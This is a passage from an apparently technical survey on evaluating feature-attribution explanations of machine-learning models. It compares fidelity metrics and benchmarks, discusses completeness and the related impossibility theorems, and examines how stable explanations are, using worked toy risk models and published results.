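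However, ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining. Suppose a hospital's model relies on one of two tests for the same condition, and an explanation correctly names that test. If the test's results are removed from the data, the new model can learn to use the other test, so accuracy barely falls and the correct explanation gets a poor score. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since each explanation method needs a new round of training at each level of removal.

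Parameter randomization, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the test that scrambles the model's learned parameters. The tester measures

similarity( φ for the trained model, φ for the randomized model )

and a high value is bad. A heatmap that barely changes may simply be tracing the outlines in the picture.

This test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is good. If someone reversed the sign of every Shapley value, the explanation would still change when the model's parameters changed, so it would pass while reporting each feature's influence in the wrong direction.

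### Models with known answers

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided the problem of opaque models by building small neural networks by hand. Each network has one known behaviour, such as adding up its inputs or letting one input cancel another, much as a programmer's unit test isolates one function. The benchmark compares each attribution with the known answer and reports the mean squared error. These are some of its results, averaged over five runs with 1,000 test cases each:

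| Behaviour of the network | Integrated Gradients | Kernel SHAP | Shapley value sampling | LIME (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| "Or" rule | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Every method handles a weighted sum, but none of the four does best on every task. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them on the "or" rule probably comes from poor estimation rather than different definitions of importance. Tests on real models can rarely isolate this kind of error.

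The benchmark also exposed a bug in Captum, a popular software library. In one network, some inputs have no effect on the predicted class, so a good method should give them no credit. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline, had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step in the wrong place. After they corrected it, the error was 0.

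Lee and colleagues also tested language models, by training a small one to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. On the version that did this most reliably, removing words one at a time scored a perfect 1.000 for locating the trigger, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.040. They suggest that the straight path Integrated Gradients follows from baseline to input makes little sense for words, since nothing lies halfway between two words.

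Known answers depend on a baseline. Lee and colleagues derived theirs by setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0. For an "or" rule, someone also has to decide how the inputs share the credit. Results on hand-built networks may not hold for trained ones. On the cancellation task, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 for the hand-built network but 0.060 for networks that learned the task from data.

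Knowing only the rule that generated the data is riskier. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa creates datasets with 48 features and known rules, trains an ordinary model on each, and compares the explanations with the rules. Moustafa deliberately chose 11 datasets ranging from those on which the model performed worst to those on which it performed best. Where the model failed to learn the rule, an explanation that faithfully showed what the model used would get a low score.

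### How much the metrics disagree

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues evaluated metrics for heatmaps using reliability tests from psychometrics, the field that checks whether the questions in a personality or ability test measure the same trait. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett's team found that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest comparison since then. LATEC applied 20 metrics, 11 of them for fidelity, to 17 explanation methods on images, 3D scans and point clouds. Two related methods show how far the rankings can diverge. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and LRP Attention combines this with a transformer's attention weights.

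| Fidelity metric, on images | Rank of LRP (of 17) | Rank of LRP Attention (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 14 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | 15 | 1 |
| ROAD (remove and debias) | 16 | 1 |
| Insertion | 14 | 4 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 12 | 16 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 17 |

LRP came first on sufficiency and 11th or lower on all ten of the other fidelity metrics. A researcher using only one metric could have called either method the best or the worst. Part of the contrast comes from naming, because "sufficiency" here measures whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same prediction, which is different from DeYoung's test of the same name. LRP Attention's ranks also come from fewer models, because it works only on transformers.

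Klein and colleagues then tested whether the metrics' ranks for a given method were closer together than chance would produce. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and Occlusion (which slides a blank window over the input), they were closer in only about 27% of cases on images. That figure covers robustness and complexity metrics as well as fidelity. For Kernel SHAP the metrics mostly agreed, and most of the fidelity metrics ranked it near the bottom. No single dataset or type of network accounted for the disagreement.

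One recommendation is to use many metrics, rank the methods on each, and report the spread of the ranks alongside the average. This protects against a researcher choosing one convenient metric, but it leaves unclear what a method's average rank across a removal test and a sufficiency test means.

DocXEval found more agreement. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on eight document datasets and four models, and correlated the rankings that the metrics produced. Five fidelity metrics correlated strongly with one another: AOPC; a related measure of the area between two removal curves; faithfulness correlation; a version of faithfulness correlation that removes features one at a time; and sufficiency. Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of features and takes the squared error between the predicted and actual change, correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5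 to 0.65.

Some of this agreement comes from the benchmark's design. The five metrics share the same feature groups and replacements, and the two area measures come from the same set of model runs. The benchmark's version of sufficiency adds features back to a blank input in order of importance, which makes it close to an insertion curve. The result shows that similar tests give similar rankings, which doesn't contradict LATEC.

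Two other metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, did not correlate with any of the rest. Monotonicity requires the output to rise at every step as features are restored, from least to most important. It is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, and most scores were 0 because a tiny dip anywhere in the curve is enough to fail. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to all methods except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unreliable.

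Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method in DocXEval, but on LATEC's images its fidelity ranks ranged from 2nd to 16th. In DocXEval, Occlusion replaces parts of the document and records how the output changes. Most of the fidelity tests use the same replacements, which may have given Occlusion an advantage. The one-at-a-time explanation of the toy model had the same advantage when the infidelity measure removed single features.

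The choice of method strongly affects what a user concludes. Saifullah and colleagues examined the top 10% of features for LayoutLMv3, a model that sorts scanned pages into types such as letters and budgets. According to Integrated Gradients, 18% of those features were parts of the page image, and most of the rest were words. The image's share was 59% according to occlusion and 83% according to raw attention. All three were among the benchmark's four best methods for fidelity, yet a developer would conclude from Integrated Gradients that the model relies mainly on the text and from raw attention that it relies mainly on the page image.

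### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement is to be expected. In their analysis, a tester who wants to measure fidelity has to make three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

fidelity of e = A over ω drawn from ν of ℓ(ω)

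where e is the explanation, ν supplies the comparisons, ℓ scores the model's response to each comparison ω, and A combines the scores. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form and prove that each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. Five of them show the range:

| Test | Comparisons | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the marked features | Output falls | One comparison |
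| AOPC | Input without the top 1, 2, 3 … features | Output falls | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Input with only the marked features | Output stays high | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Input after random changes | Change matches the prediction in size | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input without random sets of one size | Change rises and falls with the prediction | Correlation |

They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. Their proof uses one model with four yes/no features that outputs 20 when all four are present. They compare three explanations of that output, labelled A, B and C here, using the top two features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

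| Explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric has a different winner. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the reversals don't depend on some exotic behaviour.

Shanklin and colleagues give three possible sources of disagreement between metrics. People might have rival ideas of what fidelity is, they might share an idea but fill in its details differently, or they might measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. The researchers think the metrics mostly differ in the details. All eight check an explanation against the model's behaviour, but a list of important features leaves "important" undefined. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that those features alone would support it.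 In the toy model, x3 is important only in the first sense and x1 only in the second.

A tester should therefore choose a metric based on how people will use the explanation. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier depends on a hospital's watermark should remove the watermark, which is a comprehensiveness test. Someone who wants the shortest summary that still supports a decision needs a sufficiency test. Shanklin and colleagues examine one real case, a bank's procedure for explaining why it refused credit. They find that the setting justifies some choices, such as comparing the applicant with somebody who was just approved, but leaves others open.

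Their conclusion depends partly on which tests they included. The framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it excludes ROAR and would also exclude parameter randomization. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Anyone who holds that view rejects the idea of fidelity behind all eight metrics, so choosing different comparisons would not resolve the disagreement.

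### Unreliable metrics and attempts to unify them

A less charitable view is that many of the metrics don't work. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Monotonicity in DocXEval supports this view, because it gives a 0 most of the time and so can do little to rank explanations, however fidelity is defined.

Saifullah and colleagues describe Sensitivity-N as a special case of Infidelity. Both take the squared error between a predicted and an actual change. The version of Infidelity that failed in DocXEval added random noise to the raw inputs, while Sensitivity-N replaced whole groups of features and agreed fairly well with the other metrics. The failure is therefore evidence against using random noise to create the comparisons, not against the formula. It also shows that a choice of comparisons can be bad, not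 merely different.

Researchers have begun to test the metrics themselves. In 2023, Hedström and colleagues, who built the Quantus toolkit, released MetaQuantus, which tests whether a metric's scores stay almost the same after minor changes and shift after disruptive ones, as they should. Chan and colleagues (2022) checked how often metrics for text models rated faithful explanations above random ones. Moustafa adds known errors to correct answers and checks whether the score falls as the errors accumulate.

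These checks can identify a noisy or insensitive metric, and they are worth running before any benchmark. They can't show whether comprehensiveness or sufficiency is the better metric, because each would give the same scores for the toy model every time the test was repeated. When two metrics disagree, a tester can first check whether each gives stable results and distinguishes a good explanation from a random one. If both pass, the disagreement is probably about what "important" means, and more measurement will not resolve it.

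In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and look for one explanation that is best on every metric. They write ten fidelity metrics in a common notation and prove that if a certain ideal explanation exists, it gets the best possible score on all ten. They then train a neural network to approximate it. Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, the network's explanations had higher overall fidelity than those of every other method they compared.

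The proof depends heavily on the assumption that an ideal explanation exists. Such an explanation has to rank sets of features correctly. If removing one set lowers the output more than removing another, the first set's attributions must have the larger sum. In the toy model, removing x2 alone changes nothing and removing x3 alone lowers the risk by 0.2, so x3 needs a larger attribution than x2. But removing x1 and x2 together lowers the risk by 0.5, and removing x1 and x3 together lowers it by only 0.2, so x2 needs a larger attribution than x3. No set of numbers can satisfy both conditions. Even this three-feature formula has no ideal explanation, because x1 and x2 do the same job, which is common among features.

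Guo and colleagues also make the metrics more alike. Their version of infidelity is a correlation, so it no longer tests the size of the attributions, and their ten metrics include neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness under those names. The strong results are also less independent than they look, because the network learned from examples filtered by the same ten metrics that were later used to evaluate its explanations.

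## What does it mean for an explanation to be complete?

Writers on explanation use "complete" in three main senses. The attributions may add up to the whole change in the model's output (additive completeness), the features marked as important may be enough to reproduce the output (coverage), or the explanation may leave out nothing that its reader needs. An explanation can be complete in one sense and badly incomplete in another. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses the word in yet another way, for an explanation that ranks every feature.)

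### Attributions that add up

An explanation is additively complete if

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. In the toy risk model, the patient with all three features has a risk of 0.8 and the baseline risk is 0.1, so the attributions should sum to 0.7. The Shapley values (0.25, 0.25, 0.2) do. The one-at-a-time attributions (0, 0, 0.2) sum to only 0.2, because they leave out the 0.5 that comes from the two tests.

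According to Sarpong and Commey, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all guarantee additive completeness. This means that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a baseline input. SHAP usually replaces f(x′) with the model's average output over a set of reference inputs. Attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation sum to f(x). LIME's attributions add up only under certain settings, and plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion offer no such guarantee.

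The guarantee puts attributions on the same scale as the prediction, so 0.2 means 20 percentage points of risk. It also helps catch numerical errors. Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. For the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, five evenly spaced points give 0.953. A user who sees the 0.04 shortfall knows to use more points, and with 50 it almost disappears.

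Attributions can add up to the correct total even when the individual shares are wrong. For the toy patient, the attribution (0, 0, 0.7) is additively complete, but it assigns 0.7 to x3, which adds only 0.2 to the risk. Checking the sum also doesn't help compare SHAP with Integrated Gradients, because both are designed to produce the correct total.

### Marked features that are enough

With R again standing for the marked features, the formula for coverage is:

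coverage = 1 − [ f(x) − f(only R) ] / [ f(x) − f(x′) ]

The numerator is sufficiency, one of the fidelity tests described above. Dividing it by the whole change from the baseline puts the result on a common scale, where 1 means the marked features recover the full output and 0 means they do no better than the baseline. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), Carton, Rathore and Tan proposed this kind of scaling for text models and called the denominator the "null difference".

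Keeping only x1 in the toy model gives a risk of 0.6, so the top Shapley feature has a coverage of 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71. Keeping only x3, the top feature under one-at-a-time removal, gives 0.3 and a coverage of 1 − 0.5/0.7 = 0.29. The order reverses if each explanation may keep two features:

| Explanation | Sum of attributions (target 0.7) | Coverage of top feature | Coverage of top two |
|---|---|---|---|
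| Shapley | 0.7 | 0.71 (x1) | 0.71 (x1, x2) |
| One-at-a-time removal | 0.2 | 0.29 (x3) | 1.00 (x3, x1) |

The second test adds nothing to the first, so the two highest Shapley values cover no more than one of them. The removal explanation recovers the whole risk with two features, even though its attributions are far from adding up. (It gives x1 and x2 the same attribution of 0, so either could take second place.)

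Scaling matters most when a prediction depends on something being absent. Carton and colleagues examined passages that people had marked as the reasons for labelling a comment. For comments labelled as containing no personal attack, these passages were barely more informative to the model than an empty text, presumably because no particular words show the absence of an attack.

Coverage can exceed 1 when an explanation omits evidence against the prediction. Suppose a flu model gives 0.6 for a patient with sneezing, a headache and no fatigue, 0.8 given only the sneezing and headache, and 0.1 at baseline. The two symptoms then have a coverage of (0.8 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 1.4. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021), for example, keeps the score between 0 and 1. A simple cap would give the flu explanation a perfect 1 and hide its omission of the main reason for doubt.

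### What a complete attribution reveals about the model

A doctor who reads that blood pressure added 0.2 to a risk score may conclude that slightly lower blood pressure would lower the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such conclusions can be no better than random guesses. The theorem covers every method that is both additively complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

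The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes functions made of many straight pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the reference inputs lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that if a method is additively complete and gives irrelevant features zero, the attribution in such a model must be f(x) − f(x′). For example, suppose a patient has a blood pressure of 140 and the baseline is 120. In model A, the risk rises steadily from 0.3 at 120 to 0.5 at 140. In model B, it rises from 0.3 at 120 to 0.6 at 130, then falls steadily to 0.5 at 140. Blood pressure gets an attribution of 0.2 in both models, but lowering the patient's blood pressure to 138 would reduce the risk to 0.48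 in model A and increase it to 0.52 in model B.

The attribution depends on the distant baseline, but the doctor is asking about the curve close to the patient. In a rich class of models, any behaviour near the patient is compatible with any attribution, because the curve can change shape elsewhere to produce that attribution. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since a model can be a sum of one-feature curves.

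Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of tests. A test here is any rule that looks at the attributions and answers a yes/no question about the model. Its sensitivity is how often it says yes when the answer is yes, and its specificity is how often it says no when the answer is no. The theorem says that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Random guessing already achieves a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. For example, answering yes at random 90% of the time gives a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. The questions include whether a small change in a feature noticeably changes the output, whether raising a feature would help more than lowering it (which matters to a rejected loan applicant), and whether the model ignores a feature near this input.

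These are worst-case figures. Any such rule will fail on some models in the class, but a typical trained network might not be one of them. The theorem also doesn't show that additive completeness and linearity are incompatible, since SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey obscure this when they describe the result as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly to answer it. To find out whether lower blood pressure would reduce the predicted risk, a tester can run the model on many copies of the patient's record with slightly different blood pressures. If the test needed 20,000 evaluations at 10 milliseconds each, it would take a little over three minutes, which is acceptable for a loan decision but too slow for a car that is about to brake. Somebody must also decide in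 advance what the explanation is for, a decision that the designers of a general-purpose heatmap can avoid.

### Replies and later work

Enouen and Liu (2025) give the most direct reply in *InstaSHAP*. They accept that a SHAP value at one point can't answer questions about a neighbourhood, but consider it a mistake to expect that. Their example is the function cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2). The cosine crosses zero at x1 = 1/4, so the SHAP value of x1 is 0 there, although x1 clearly matters. Someone who plots the SHAP value over the whole range of x1 can see the curve and answer all of Bilodeau's questions. This defends SHAP by replacing one explanation with many, so in practice it's close to the remedy of querying the model repeatedly.

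Enouen and Liu think that SHAP's real weakness is interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Three versions of the toy model show the problem. Each gives the patient with all three features a risk of 0.8 and Shapley values of (0.25, 0.25, 0.2):

| How the two tests combine | Formula | Risk if the first test were negative |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 + 0.5·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3 | 0.80 |
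| Each adds separately | 0.1 + 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.2·x3 | 0.55 |
| Both are needed | 0.1 + 0.5·x1·x2 + 0.2·x3 | 0.30 |

A doctor who sees only the prediction and its additively complete explanation can't tell which model produced them. The 0.25 attributed to the first test matches that test's effect only in the second model, which has no interactions.

As a practical check, Enouen and Liu recommend training an additive model, whose output is the sum of one curve per feature, on the same data as the black box. If it is as accurate as the black box, SHAP is generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it is much less accurate, interactions probably matter and SHAP will obscure them. Additive models often do well on tabular data, but they did much worse than the black box in the paper's experiment on classifying photographs of birds.

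Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a more pessimistic result about models of tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the patient. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other patients in tiny regions that avoid those inputs, so it can predict anything for them without changing the explanation. Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

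The result holds even for additive models in which the curve for each feature is a tree of unlimited depth. It is compatible with Enouen and Liu's result because they assume that the user sees the SHAP values over a feature's entire range, while Günther and colleagues allow only finitely many explanations. Günther and colleagues also use a strict standard, counting only what a user can rule out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable without ruling them out.

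The same paper shows that additive completeness can't be the only reason explanations are uninformative. Plain gradients lack this property, and they are also uninformative when they can change arbitrarily fast. For a tree-based model, SHAP becomes informative once the user knows that the tree's depth is limited. Gradients become informative once the user knows a limit on how large they are and how quickly they change. A supplier could therefore make an explanation more useful by stating how simple or stable the model is.

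Taimeskhanov and Garreau reach a similar conclusion about smooth models. They show that any linear, additively complete method that assigns zero to irrelevant features must return the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. With a further continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the remainder, which disappears for a linear model. In that case, the attribution does show how the output responds to small changes. For curved models, they consider the requirements "overly restrictive" and keep only linearity.

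Some developers no longer require an explanation's scores to sum to the prediction. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the impossibility theorem as a reason for dropping this requirement when scoring words. *VARSHAP* (2025) bases its attributions on variance to reduce the influence of distant inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to such methods, but a tester still has to check whether they describe local behaviour correctly.

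### Complete for whom, and in how many seconds?

An explanation can add up and have full coverage and still omit what its reader needs. *Signal or noise?*, a study of heatmaps for electrocardiograms, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, the part of the trace where the heart's main chambers recover after a beat. The model may have used the wave's height, shape or timing, and the heatmap doesn't show which. A cardiologist could interpret these three features quite differently.

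The toy patient's shortest explanation has the same kind of gap. It lists only the first test and the separate risk factor, which together recover the full risk of 0.8, so its coverage is perfect. Suppose the doctor suspects that the first test was a false positive. From the list, she would expect a negative result to lower the risk to 0.3. But the risk would stay at 0.8, because the second test, omitted as redundant, supports the prediction just as well.

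An additively complete explanation can be too long to use in the time available. For a model with 40 lab values, it contains up to 40 numbers, and a clinician responding to an alarm may have only seconds, as may a driver deciding whether to take the wheel. People normally explain something by picking out a few of its many causes, according to work by Tim Miller cited in *A Unified Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing the Transparency of Explainable AI* (Islam, Jahin and colleagues, 2024).

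The simplest way to shorten the list is to show the three largest attributions and combine the rest in a line called "other factors". This preserves the total but can hide a conflict. If the other factors sum to +0.05, they may all be negligible, or they may consist of +0.30 and −0.25. Showing their positive and negative totals separately takes one more line and lets the clinician see any substantial opposing evidence.

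Another option is to group related features. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* describes a model that uses many features from each signal, and adds up their Shapley values to get one number per signal. Averages would not have added up to the total. For the toy patient, grouping gives 0.5 for the two tests together and 0.2 for the other risk factor. This is shorter than the original list and arguably clearer, since the tests concern the same condition.

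A preference for brevity can also distort heatmap scores. Islam and colleagues measure completeness with coverage ratios, but they also give each map an interpretability score. Forty per cent of that score depends on how much of the attribution falls in the highest-ranked pixels, and another 40% on how much falls in one connected region. Suppose a model relies equally on every part of a scan because a disease affects both lungs evenly. An accurate map would put only a tenth of the attribution in the top tenth of the pixels, so it would score worse for concentration than a map that misleadingly picked out one spot.

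Designers don't have to give every reader the same explanation. A car could show the driver only that it is braking for a pedestrian on the left, and store the full attributions for an investigator who has days to study a crash. For the short version, software could list the smallest set of features that reaches a chosen coverage, such as 90%. In the toy model, that takes two features. If it takes 25, no short list can account for the prediction, and a warning that the prediction depends on many small factors would serve the clinician better.

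## How stable should an explanation be?

Evaluators need to judge an explanation's robustness separately for changes to the input, the random sampling and the trained model. Dembinsky and colleagues group changes to the input and to the model under one quality, continuity, but the causes differ. If a heatmap changes when a radiologist reruns the software on the same scan, the model can't be the cause, but it may well be if the heatmap changes after retraining.

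### Measuring the effect of a small change in the input

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, look for the largest change in the explanation anywhere near the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for the input x, y is an altered input, r is the largest alteration allowed, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squares). A low score is good. Nobody can try every y, so testers such as Saifullah and colleagues add random noise several times and take the largest change they see, which may not be the largest possible. They also report the average change, which can hide a rare but large jump. Doubling every attribution doubles both scores.

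Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide by the size of the alteration. The result is a local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε

They think no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods. Yeh and colleagues point out that the estimate can be infinite for the gradients of many common networks, because those gradients jump at certain points. Dividing by a small alteration also magnifies random noise. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, altering the input by 0.001 can produce a ratio of 50 even if the alteration has no effect.

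Islam and colleagues use cosine similarity, which later becomes one part of their composite score:

cosine similarity = φ(x)·φ(y) / (‖φ(x)‖·‖φ(y)‖)

A score of 1 means the two lists of attributions are in the same proportions. The score avoids the problem of scale but misses real changes in size. If every attribution fell by half, the score would still be 1.

None of these formulas accounts for whether the model's output changed, but *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) states in words that explanations should be close if the inputs are close and the outputs are similar.

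### The same risk for a different reason

The toy risk model, f = 0.1 + 0.5·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3, shows why even that condition is questionable. Take the patient with all three features and change the second test from positive to negative. The risk stays at 0.8, because the first test is still positive, but the explanations change:

| Explanation | x2 = 1 | x2 = 0 | Length of the change | Cosine similarity |
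|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | (0.25, 0.25, 0.2) | (0.5, 0, 0.2) | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| One-at-a-time removal | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0.5, 0, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Same numbers for everyone | (0.25, 0.25, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.2) | 0 | 1 |

This is the smallest change possible with yes/no features, and it left the output the same, so the Shapley explanation fails the 2020 condition. But the explanation is accurate. The two tests together accounted for 0.5 of the original patient's risk, while the first test alone accounts for that 0.5 in the new patient. If the first test were a false positive, the original patient's risk would stay at 0.8, but the new patient's would fall to 0.3. A doctor would want the explanation to reflect that difference.

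The explanation in the last row gets a perfect score on every robustness measure but gives no information about the patient. Yeh and colleagues point out more generally that sensitivity is lowest when the explanation is constant. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) also treats a very small Lipschitz value as a fault, because it means the explanation responds too little to the input.

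Some instability is harder to defend. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two gradient heatmaps looked very different. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, as Sarpong and Commey note, so instability is a security problem.

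Even the dog's heatmaps may have shown the gradients correctly, since a network's gradients can change abruptly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. A developer debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise. Someone who hopes to learn about a disease from the model needs the influences that persist across similar patients.

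Whatever its purpose, an explanation should not be much more sensitive than the model itself. Yeh and colleagues show that if it is, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby, meaning that it predicts the model's behaviour badly there. They therefore recommend averaging the explanations of many nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does. On images of handwritten digits, this reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 but max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

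*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging can drastically reduce fidelity. Averaging the Shapley values of the two toy patients gives both the same explanation, (0.375, 0.125, 0.2), but it now attributes a 0.125 increase in risk to the second patient's negative test.

### Another run on the same input

Differences between explanations from repeated runs on the same input and model are easier to judge, because they can't reflect anything the model did. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures these differences for LIME by running it several times, correlating the rankings of image regions from each pair of runs, and averaging the correlations.

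The noise between runs can be larger than the effect a researcher wants to study. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests whether grouping numerical features into bands changes the explanations. LIME's attributions changed in all six conditions, but only two of those changes were larger than the differences between repeated runs of LIME. Every robustness study could include this check, since it needs only a few extra runs with different random seeds.

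Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the problem on four tabular datasets in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. SHAP fills in "absent" features with values from a background sample of other people, here 100 of them. The researchers drew five different samples and compared the resulting explanations pair by pair. They judged how large the differences were by comparing them with the differences among artificially randomized explanations.

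Almost no pair exceeded the reference when the change was measured by its length. When it was measured by the overlap between the three most important features, 24% to 49% of pairs from one type of neural network exceeded the reference for that measure, depending on the dataset. The size of this difference depends partly on how the researchers set the two references. The single most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons on a credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, a result that doesn't depend on either reference.

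Small numerical changes can reorder a list when the attributions are close together. Suppose one run gives the toy patient (0.26, 0.24, 0.20) and another gives (0.22, 0.25, 0.23). The change has a length of only 0.05, but the order goes from x1, x2, x3 to x2, x3, x1. Showing the two tests as tied would be more honest than ranking them. A bank with similarly unstable attributions would give a rejected applicant a different "main reason" after each run.

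A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues found that uncertain predictions usually had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, confident predictions sometimes had the less stable ones. A stable method can also be inaccurate. Summarizing the background data with a few cluster centres made SHAP much more repeatable. But for a decision tree, judged by their top three features, 89% of the resulting explanations differed from a calculation with the full background data by more than the reference, compared with 6% for random samples. The summary defines a slightly different baseline, so the explanations consistently measure feature contributions against that baseline instead of the original one.

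The instability comes from the sampling used to estimate Shapley values, since the values themselves don't vary. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP almost deterministic and perfectly stable on two datasets. Where sampling is unavoidable, Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. That can be slow. A single run of explanations for 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days.

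### A retrained model

Suppose that the two tests in the toy model always agree in the training data. A retrained model might then ignore the second test and use f = 0.1 + 0.5·x1 + 0.2·x3. It would make the same predictions on those data, but the Shapley values for the patient with all three features would change from (0.25, 0.25, 0.2) to (0.5, 0, 0.2). Each explanation is correct for its own model. (A theorem about retraining and correlated features, discussed below, makes this problem more general.)

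*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports that equally accurate versions of a logistic regression using 1,000 genes produced different lists of important genes. SHAP always gives the same logistic regression the same explanation, so the differences came from the models. An auditor can accept this because she wants to know what one particular model does. But a biologist who wants to know which genes matter in a disease can't rely on a list that changes from one equally good model to another.

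When a heatmap changes, the cause is less clear. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a network that detects COVID-19 pneumonia. After further training, its accuracy is unchanged, but Grad-CAM highlights different parts of the image. The network may have begun to use different evidence, or Grad-CAM may have reacted to a change that didn't matter. A second attribution method could help determine which happened. A claim that a model's explanations are stable should at least name the method that produced them.

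Hwang and colleagues changed the random seeds for training and for SHAP separately to compare how much each affected the explanations. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, and less on the two with about 45,000. A developer could use the same comparison to decide whether to gather more training data or increase the number of SHAP samples.

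### Adding features to an explanation

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, show the model only the features that an explanation marks, then add a few more and check whether the prediction changes. In one photograph, the patches that LIME marked were enough for an image network to recognize a loggerhead turtle. With three more patches, the network predicted "coral reef".

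An explanation is hard-stable with radius r if no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. Soft stability replaces this all-or-nothing condition with a rate:

τᵣ = share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged

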